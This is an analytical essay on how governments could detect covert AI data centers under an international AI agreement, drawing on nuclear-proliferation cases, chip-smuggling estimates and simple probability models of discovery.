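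On July 17, 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about nuclear material it had discovered (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Zappei reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The IAEA also listed a plant that had made fuel for the reactor. Syria reported the material almost 19 years after the bombing, although inspectors and intelligence agencies had studied the country's nuclear past closely.

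Some governments knew more than the public did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites Israeli officials who said that material from the al-Kibar project was at "Site 99", which Israel had been monitoring closely for two years. If this is the store that Syria declared, Israel knew of it before the IAEA did, though perhaps many years after Syria filled it.

The number of discoveries can't reveal how many programs went undiscovered. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear clandestine efforts that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The total depends on the share that outsiders find:

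total programs = discovered programs ÷ share discovered

If outsiders find 90% of programs, four discoveries imply between four and five in all. If they find half, there were eight.

Secret nuclear programs tend to be discovered eventually. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's program after the 1991 Gulf War, South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, and Syria's uranium was still in the country when the government fell. A covert data center might leave less evidence. Its owner could move or scrap the chips within a few years, and an empty data hall has no equivalent of the uranium particles that nuclear work leaves in soil.

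### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog also model the contest between states that hide nuclear programs and the agencies that look for them. They expect AI, 3D printing and similar tools to make hiding easier by reducing the need for specialists and conspicuous factories. Commercial demand improves these tools continuously, while detection has mostly improved in jumps after a crisis. For example, the discoveries in Iraq led to broader inspection rights.

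The model gives hiding a score, P, and detection a score, D. The difference between them is the hiders' lead:

lead = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, because Allison and Herzog judge that detection is ahead today. P then follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120:

P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g sets the speed of growth. D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In an alternative that the paper calls a "moonshot", governments invest heavily in detection, and D rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The next formula converts the lead into a chance of detecting a secret program:

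chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(k × lead))

The constant k is 0.4, or 0.6 with the moonshot. The chance of discovery never falls below 10%, since even a very well hidden program might be found by luck. The model assumes 0.05 attempts a year, based on ten capable states that each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting a secret program. In an "opportunism" version, this rate climbs toward 0.2 a year as the hiders' lead grows past about 40 points.

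The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the probability of at least one in brackets.

| Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| 25 months | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
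| 7 months | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

The results depend mostly on when P overtakes D, because the detection formula is steep. Detection catches 98% of attempts when it is 10 points ahead, but only 12% when it is 10 points behind. After the crossover, undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.045 a year (0.05 × 0.9) unless opportunism raises the rate. In the slowest case, P overtakes D after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years of exposure, and 3.7 × 0.045 gives the 0.17 in the table.

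The moonshot postpones the crossover, the point at which P overtakes D. In the slowest case, it prevents the crossover within the decade. In the fastest case, it delays the crossover only from about 1.1 years to 1.4 years, so the moonshot achieves very little unless opportunism is a factor. Allison and Herzog conclude that if hiding tools improve that quickly, governments would gain more by controlling the tools or by reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

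The paper presents the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the model's inputs are largely judgments. The paper chose k to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of violations, but at the starting lead of −30 its formula gives a detection chance above 99.99%. This matters little, since a 90% chance would add only about 0.03 undetected attempts before the crossover in the slowest case. A larger problem is the paper's claim that raising the 10% minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. By its own formula, the risk would fall by only about 6%, which weakens its advice that raising the minimum is among the best investments.

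The model's general pattern could apply to data centers, because as chips become more efficient, a site with a given computing capacity uses less power and gives off less heat. The model's numbers don't apply, because it combines every means of detection, from satellites to spies, and ignores false alarms, which dominate any search for a building that looks like thousands of others.

### How data centers differ

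The table compares two of the nuclear sites with a data center that draws 100 MW. The power figure for Fordow is based on the 3,000 centrifuges in its original design, at a generous 300 watts each, including support equipment. Construction there is counted from 2006 to the start of enrichment around the end of 2011.

| | Al-Kibar | Fordow | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in full operation | About 25 MW | Under 1 MW | 100 MW |
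| Electricity needed | Mainly for pumps and controls | Under 1 MW | 100 MW |
| Construction time | 6 years | About 5 years | Typically 18–30 months |
| What it could pass for | A plain industrial building | Military tunnels | A warehouse or another data center |

A data center's heat and power use make it easier to find. The reactor would have released a quarter as much heat as the data center, and Fordow releases less than a hundredth as much. Fordow therefore shows that a state can put a small source of heat under a mountain, but hiding a large one there would be much harder. Among the programs that Allison and Herzog count, Iraq's may be closer to the data center in its demand for power, because it separated uranium with electromagnets, which use far more electricity than centrifuges. They note that the IAEA's safeguards largely missed Iraq's program.

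A data center can be built quickly, which helps an owner who wants to hide it. xAI said that it built Colossus 1, in an existing factory, in 122 days. If outsiders took as long to notice a data center as they took to notice al-Kibar, it would have been running for years before anyone looked at it closely. However, searchers have much better satellite coverage than they did in 2001. The free Sentinel-2 archive would probably include at least coarse images of the site from the months before the roof went on.

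The largest difference is that an analyst who correctly identified an AI data center would still have to show that it broke a rule. The US officials said that only North Korea had built reactors of the al-Kibar type in the previous 35 years, and Syria was obliged to declare any reactor, so showing that the building was a reactor was nearly enough to show a violation. Data centers are common and usually legal. Strider (2025), a company that sells intelligence drawn from public sources, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

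US officials had high confidence that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had not found the other parts of one.

### Four forms of cover

Published work on verification discusses several ways a state might keep a data center from attracting attention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions underground sites, disguise as another kind of energy-intensive facility, and computing spread over many small sites. The Federation of American Scientists warns about data centers in existing commercial or industrial buildings. A state might also develop its capabilities under the legal cover of a civilian program, a method for which Allison and Herzog describe a nuclear parallel.

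A search for new construction can miss a data center in an existing industrial building, but the data center still needs power and releases heat. Images may show new cooling equipment, or warm equipment at night beside a factory that has supposedly closed. Some designs, such as Amazon's buildings without visible fans, make even these signs hard to see. The best additional evidence would come from checking the building's stated purpose, as the IAEA did with Syria's pumps. A real factory's electricity use should be consistent with its deliveries, output and staff. Utility records and a visit could settle most cases.

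An underground site leaves tunnel entrances, roads and excavated rock. At the density given earlier for a small AI data center, 100 MW of computing would need about 20,000 square meters of floor. If the halls were 5 m high, the builders would remove 100,000 cubic meters of rock, and more for the tunnels. Images can reveal digging on this scale but not its purpose, as the dispute over Kolang Gaz La shows. Heat is a better clue because it has to leave the site. Air outlets large enough for 100 MW should be conspicuous, but a water outlet could resemble other infrastructure. An analyst would therefore want temperature measurements of the water, testimony from builders, and eventually an inspection.

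An owner who disguises a facility by declaring a civilian use admits that the building is a data center and conceals only what its chips are doing, or how many there are. Every physical signature can therefore be present without revealing the deception, and more images would hardly help. Inspectors would need to count the chips, examine records of their use and interview the staff, and the agreement would have to give them the right to do so.

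A project split among many small sites has a weak signature at each one, but it still needs as many chips in total, and searchers have more places where they might find part of it. Purchases, imports and payments are therefore more promising evidence than images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centers need. This would work less well against an owner who had stockpiled chips before the agreement or could make them domestically.

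People could expose any of the four. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, and cites a US program that pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million. A state that runs a secret data center could block its employees from contacting anyone, so the paper also suggests regular in-person interviews. Inspectors could interview only the employees they knew about, so the interviews would be more useful at declared sites.

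Automated search doesn't remove the need for such evidence. Allison and Herzog note that early attempts to combine thermal images with AI are promising, but that deliberate concealment still makes nuclear sites difficult to detect automatically. Image classifiers can also be deceived, and *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines this threat to satellite analysis.

### Speculation about Beijing's military complex

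The best-known public suggestion of a specific hidden site concerns a military complex under construction southwest of Beijing. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Webster, a senior fellow at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, proposes that the complex could conceal a large AI data center. Webster points to its size, tight security, signs of underground construction and a nearby lake that could provide cooling.

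Images support a much narrower claim. According to Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center*, they show a complex of about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers), which military experts expect to become a command center. A bunker for commanders would explain the security and the digging. Webster acknowledges there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and calls the search for data center infrastructure a preliminary review by a non-specialist.

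Webster adds that a covert program would try to conceal any evidence. This is true, but it applies equally to every guarded construction site, so it doesn't make this one more likely to hold a data center.

Parts of the idea are testable. If a site released 1,000 MW of heat into a lake of one square kilometer, the water would receive 1,000 watts per square meter day and night, as much as full sunlight delivers. Such a lake would be unlikely to freeze in a Beijing winter, and free satellite images could show whether it did. Ice would be evidence against a large data center that used the lake for cooling, but not against a small one or one that released its heat elsewhere. If the lake stayed open, the power supply would be worth checking, since the complex would also need a grid connection of about a gigawatt or its own power plant.

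## Estimates of the odds of finding a covert site

No published test appears to have measured how often searchers find covert data centers. Such a test would need hidden sites whose locations the testers knew and the searchers did not. Published estimates therefore rest on judgment or on comparisons with other kinds of secret activity.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of working AI computing capacity. That figure isn't a detection rate for covert sites, because most owners of the sites in the database didn't try to hide them. A site whose owner does try should be harder to find, but a government has spies and better satellites than a research group does.

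### Ten verification methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) was an early attempt to list the options. It describes ten methods, five of which a government could use without the suspected state's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others require access for inspectors, and the last two require chips that track their own location or report forbidden uses.

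The paper draws on published research and informal interviews with experts, but it doesn't give a probability of detection for any method. It describes a way to evade each one. For example, putting the data center inside a power plant could defeat energy monitoring, and shell companies could hide payments.

The paper hopes that several imperfect methods can cover each other's weaknesses. If each of the five had a 20% chance of exposing a site, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%:

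1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

But one decision can defeat several methods at once. A data center inside a coastal power station could use the station's electricity and seawater intake, which would weaken both energy monitoring and remote sensing. If the chips were also made domestically, there might be no imports or foreign payments to trace. Whistleblowing would then be the only method left, and the chance of finding the site would fall back to 20%.

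The paper acknowledges that methods requiring no access are limited against a concerted effort to hide a data center. It recommends exercises in which one team plans how to hide a data center and another plans how to find it. Running such an exercise with real images and known hiding places could provide the missing detection rate.

### AI 2040: Plan A

A more recent analysis is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, move almost all AI chips to licensed data centers and let each other's auditors inspect them. Each side expects the other to cheat, so a supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing capacity China could hide.

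The supplement assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% confidence interval) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

Those small percentages are still a lot of hardware. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The upper end is two and a half times Colossus 2's current capacity. In one branch of the scenario, China's covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or roughly 400 MW of IT power with chips like those at Abilene.

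Scott Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could locate at least 98.5% of existing chips, which is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's interval. He explains that most chips are in data centers that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much power. The countries would find the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia.

Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar argument in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize. He says about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that countries could declare, and argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. Kokotajlo's figure does not independently confirm Alexander's, since both helped write the scenario. It also describes where companies put chips when they have little reason to hide them, and an agreement would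 give some owners a reason to do so.

On this account, overhead images would be most useful for the chips that are easiest to find, and locating the others would depend on sales records. In the scenario, the governments become very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but this is because of new technology, including lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private information.

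A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a passage from Plan A that gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory. The project's chance of escaping detection could be higher, because to win it would have to both stay hidden and make progress fast enough. For example, a project with a 60% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of then being fast enough would have a 9% chance of victory.

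Slow progress may explain much of the low figure. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Plan A could therefore work for a while even with a fairly weak search. Alexander warns that this protection won't last, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let a few scattered supercomputers train a dangerous system.

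China could benefit from cheating even without winning, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. A state might therefore try a covert project despite poor odds, but this incentive doesn't make the project harder to find.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Smugglers have already moved chips on a scale comparable to Plan A's estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, which is roughly 3% of the world's computing capacity and a third of China's.

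Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a company that lacked the capacity to use them. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. No court has yet ruled on most of the allegations.

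Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and divided the result by the share of smuggling it assumed had been detected. Its median for this detection rate is 25%. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, although a note puts the upper limit at 60%. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 190,000 in all, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million.

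The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the chips each one sold. It gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 for that year. Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

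The 25% detection rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it can't be applied directly to covert data centers. A shipment counts as detected even if the evidence emerges long after the chips have gone. Epoch AI points out that catching one repeat offender can expose many earlier shipments. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would need to find out sooner and learn where the chips went.

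The record casts some doubt on Plan A's interval. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e, or around 2% of the world's capacity. If three-quarters of that left no public trace, as a 25% detection rate implies, about 1.6% escaped notice in a single year, slightly above the top of the supplement's interval. The supplement assumes much better enforcement, so the two figures could both be right if that enforcement happens.

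Sales records are also less dependable than Alexander's account suggests, because a smuggler's records can end at a shell company. But the Megaspeed case shows that comparing the number of chips installed at a buyer's sites with the number it imported can reveal a gap without satellite images.

Missing chips aren't necessarily in hidden data centers, however. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in China, and one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Reselling the chips is legal there, so many buyers may have installed them in ordinary data centers. A government that wanted a large covert site would have to gather chips in one place and supply them with power and cooling, and satellite images might then help find it.

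### Chances over several years

A simple model can show how much the assumptions matter. All its inputs are illustrative. If searchers have the same chance, p, of finding a site each year, and each year is independent of the others, then:

chance of finding it within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 20% yearly chance of discovery gives a cumulative chance of 59% over four years and 89% over ten. A 40% yearly chance gives 87% over four years and 99% over ten. If Plan A is right that a covert project would need more than a decade, even a mediocre search would probably find it in time. A project that needed only 18 months would face a 28% chance of discovery at the 20% yearly rate.

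The chances of finding a site in different years are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides a site one year usually still hides it the next. Syria's false walls, for example, concealed the shape of its reactor in every image. Suppose that half of covert sites have a visible signature, and that each year searchers find 40% of the visible sites not yet found. They never find the other half. The chance of finding a given covert site is then 20% in the first year, as before, but only 44% over four years, and it can never exceed 50%.

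The yearly chance of detection may also change over time. Construction is conspicuous, so a site that goes unnoticed while being built may be harder to find afterward. More efficient chips could reduce its heat and power use. If the yearly chance began at 20% and halved every two years, the total chance after ten years would be 51%, compared with 89% if it stayed at 20%. That decline would require new chips, and buying them would create another opportunity for detection. Leaks also become more likely as former employees and old invoices accumulate.

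### One large site or ten small ones

An owner might divide the chips among several sites to make each one less conspicuous. Suppose searchers have a 60% chance of finding one large site, but only a 10% chance of finding each of ten small ones. If the ten chances are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Splitting the project therefore makes it slightly more likely that some part of it will be found. Splitting would help the owner only if the chance of finding each small site fell below about 8.8%.

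On average, searchers find one of the ten small sites, which leaves 90% of the capacity hidden, whereas finding the large site would expose all of it. One small site might be enough to prove a violation, and its staff or suppliers might lead searchers to the others. But its owner could dismiss it as an ordinary data center that somebody forgot to declare.

The 65% also assumes that the chance of finding each site is independent of the others, but ten sites built to one design share its weaknesses. If there is a 50% chance that the design defeats the search completely, and otherwise a 20% chance of finding each site, the average is still 10% per site, but the chance of finding at least one falls to 45%. However, analysts who found one site would then know what to look for at the others.

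The advantage of splitting also depends on the project's total size. A project with 500,000 H100e at Abilene's efficiency would need 400 MW. If the owner split it into ten 40 MW sites, the cooling at each would still be conspicuous unless disguised. With 100 sites of 4 MW, the cooling would look much more ordinary, but the owner would have to staff and connect 100 buildings.

### What an ambiguous image changes

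Finding a suspicious building is only part of detection. Analysts also have to decide how much an image should change their minds, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

probability after the image = P × H ÷ [P × H + (1 − P) × F]

P is the probability that the building is a covert data center, before anyone examines the image. H is the probability of seeing a particular feature if the building is a covert data center, and F is the probability of seeing that feature if it is an ordinary building.

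For example, the feature might be more cooling equipment than the building's stated purpose requires. If 60% of covert sites and 10% of ordinary buildings have it, it is six times as likely at a covert site. The table applies the rule to three starting points.

| What analysts knew beforehand | Before the image | If it shows the extra cooling | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten covert sites exist among a million buildings | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.0004% |
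| Weak suspicion of this building | 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| A partly reliable informant named it | 30% | 72% | 16% |

The same image is very useful after a tip, though almost worthless in a blind search. Even after a tip, it isn't conclusive, whether or not it shows extra cooling. If it shows none, there is still a 16% chance that the informant was right, because 40% of covert sites would also show none.

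A second image of the same equipment adds very little, because the two images aren't independent. Applying the rule a second time would raise the estimate from 72% to 94%, but this would count the same evidence twice.

Plan A counts a violation as detected only when the evidence is unambiguous. If that means 95% certainty, analysts who began at 30% would need evidence about 44 times as likely at a covert site as at an ordinary building, and the image is only six times as likely. A government could therefore strongly suspect a site for years without being able to prove it, as happened with some of the secret nuclear facilities.

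Disguise brings H and F closer together. If the owner reduces the extra cooling until it is visible at only 10% of covert sites, it becomes as common there as at ordinary buildings, and the image no longer changes the odds. The owner could also increase F by adding useless cooling equipment to ordinary buildings, which a state could afford more easily than a company.

### Where software would help

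For imagery alone, the yearly chance of finding a site can be broken into four parts:

yearly chance = coverage × signature × ranking × attribution

Coverage is the chance that a person or program examines usable images of the site during the year. Signature is the chance that the site shows anything distinctive. Ranking is the chance that the site then ranks high enough among the suspects for people to investigate it. Attribution is the chance that their investigation establishes what the site is.

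Software should increase coverage the most. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a US technology and security think tank, reports that computer vision is already proven for detecting changes across wide areas and for continuously monitoring particular objects. Yet it finds that US intelligence and defense organizations still rely mainly on people to interpret images. If so, existing technology may be able to improve coverage substantially.

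Software can also check every new image of thousands of places, so with more frequent satellite passes it might catch a week when the roof was open or the chillers were arriving, if one of that week's images was clear. It can also combine faint clues to rank candidate sites better, but this helps only if investigators have time to work through the false alarms at the top of the list.

In the table below, we assume that software raises coverage from 20% to 90% and ranking from 50% to 90%, while attribution stays at 50%. The yearly chance of finding a site with a visible signature then rises from 5% to about 40%. For the ten-year figures, we also assume that a site without a visible signature never acquires one.

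| Chance that the site has a visible signature | Yearly chance, people alone | Yearly chance, with software | Ten years, people alone | Ten years, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (little disguise) | 4.5% | 36% | 36% | 89% |
| 50% (partial disguise) | 2.5% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% (thorough disguise) | 0.5% | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Software makes the yearly chance of finding a site eight times as large in every row. With it, a search for a poorly disguised site would probably succeed, whereas without it the search would probably fail. The chance of finding a thoroughly disguised site is still only 10% after ten years, because the program examines images of the site but they show nothing distinctive.

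The ten-year figures also assume that investigators get an independent 50% chance of attribution every year. That is optimistic if the owner never lets inspectors in. If half of the suspicious sites could never be identified from outside, the 89% in the top row would drop to about 45%. A better image classifier wouldn't help much, since the missing evidence is inside the building.

Inspection rights would address attribution but do little to expose the thoroughly disguised site. With perfect attribution, the chance of finding it in a given year would double to about 8%, but the chance of finding it within ten years would remain 10%. Evidence that doesn't depend on the site's appearance would help much more. If a leak had a 10% chance of exposing the site each year, independently of the images, the ten-year chance would rise from 10% to 69%.
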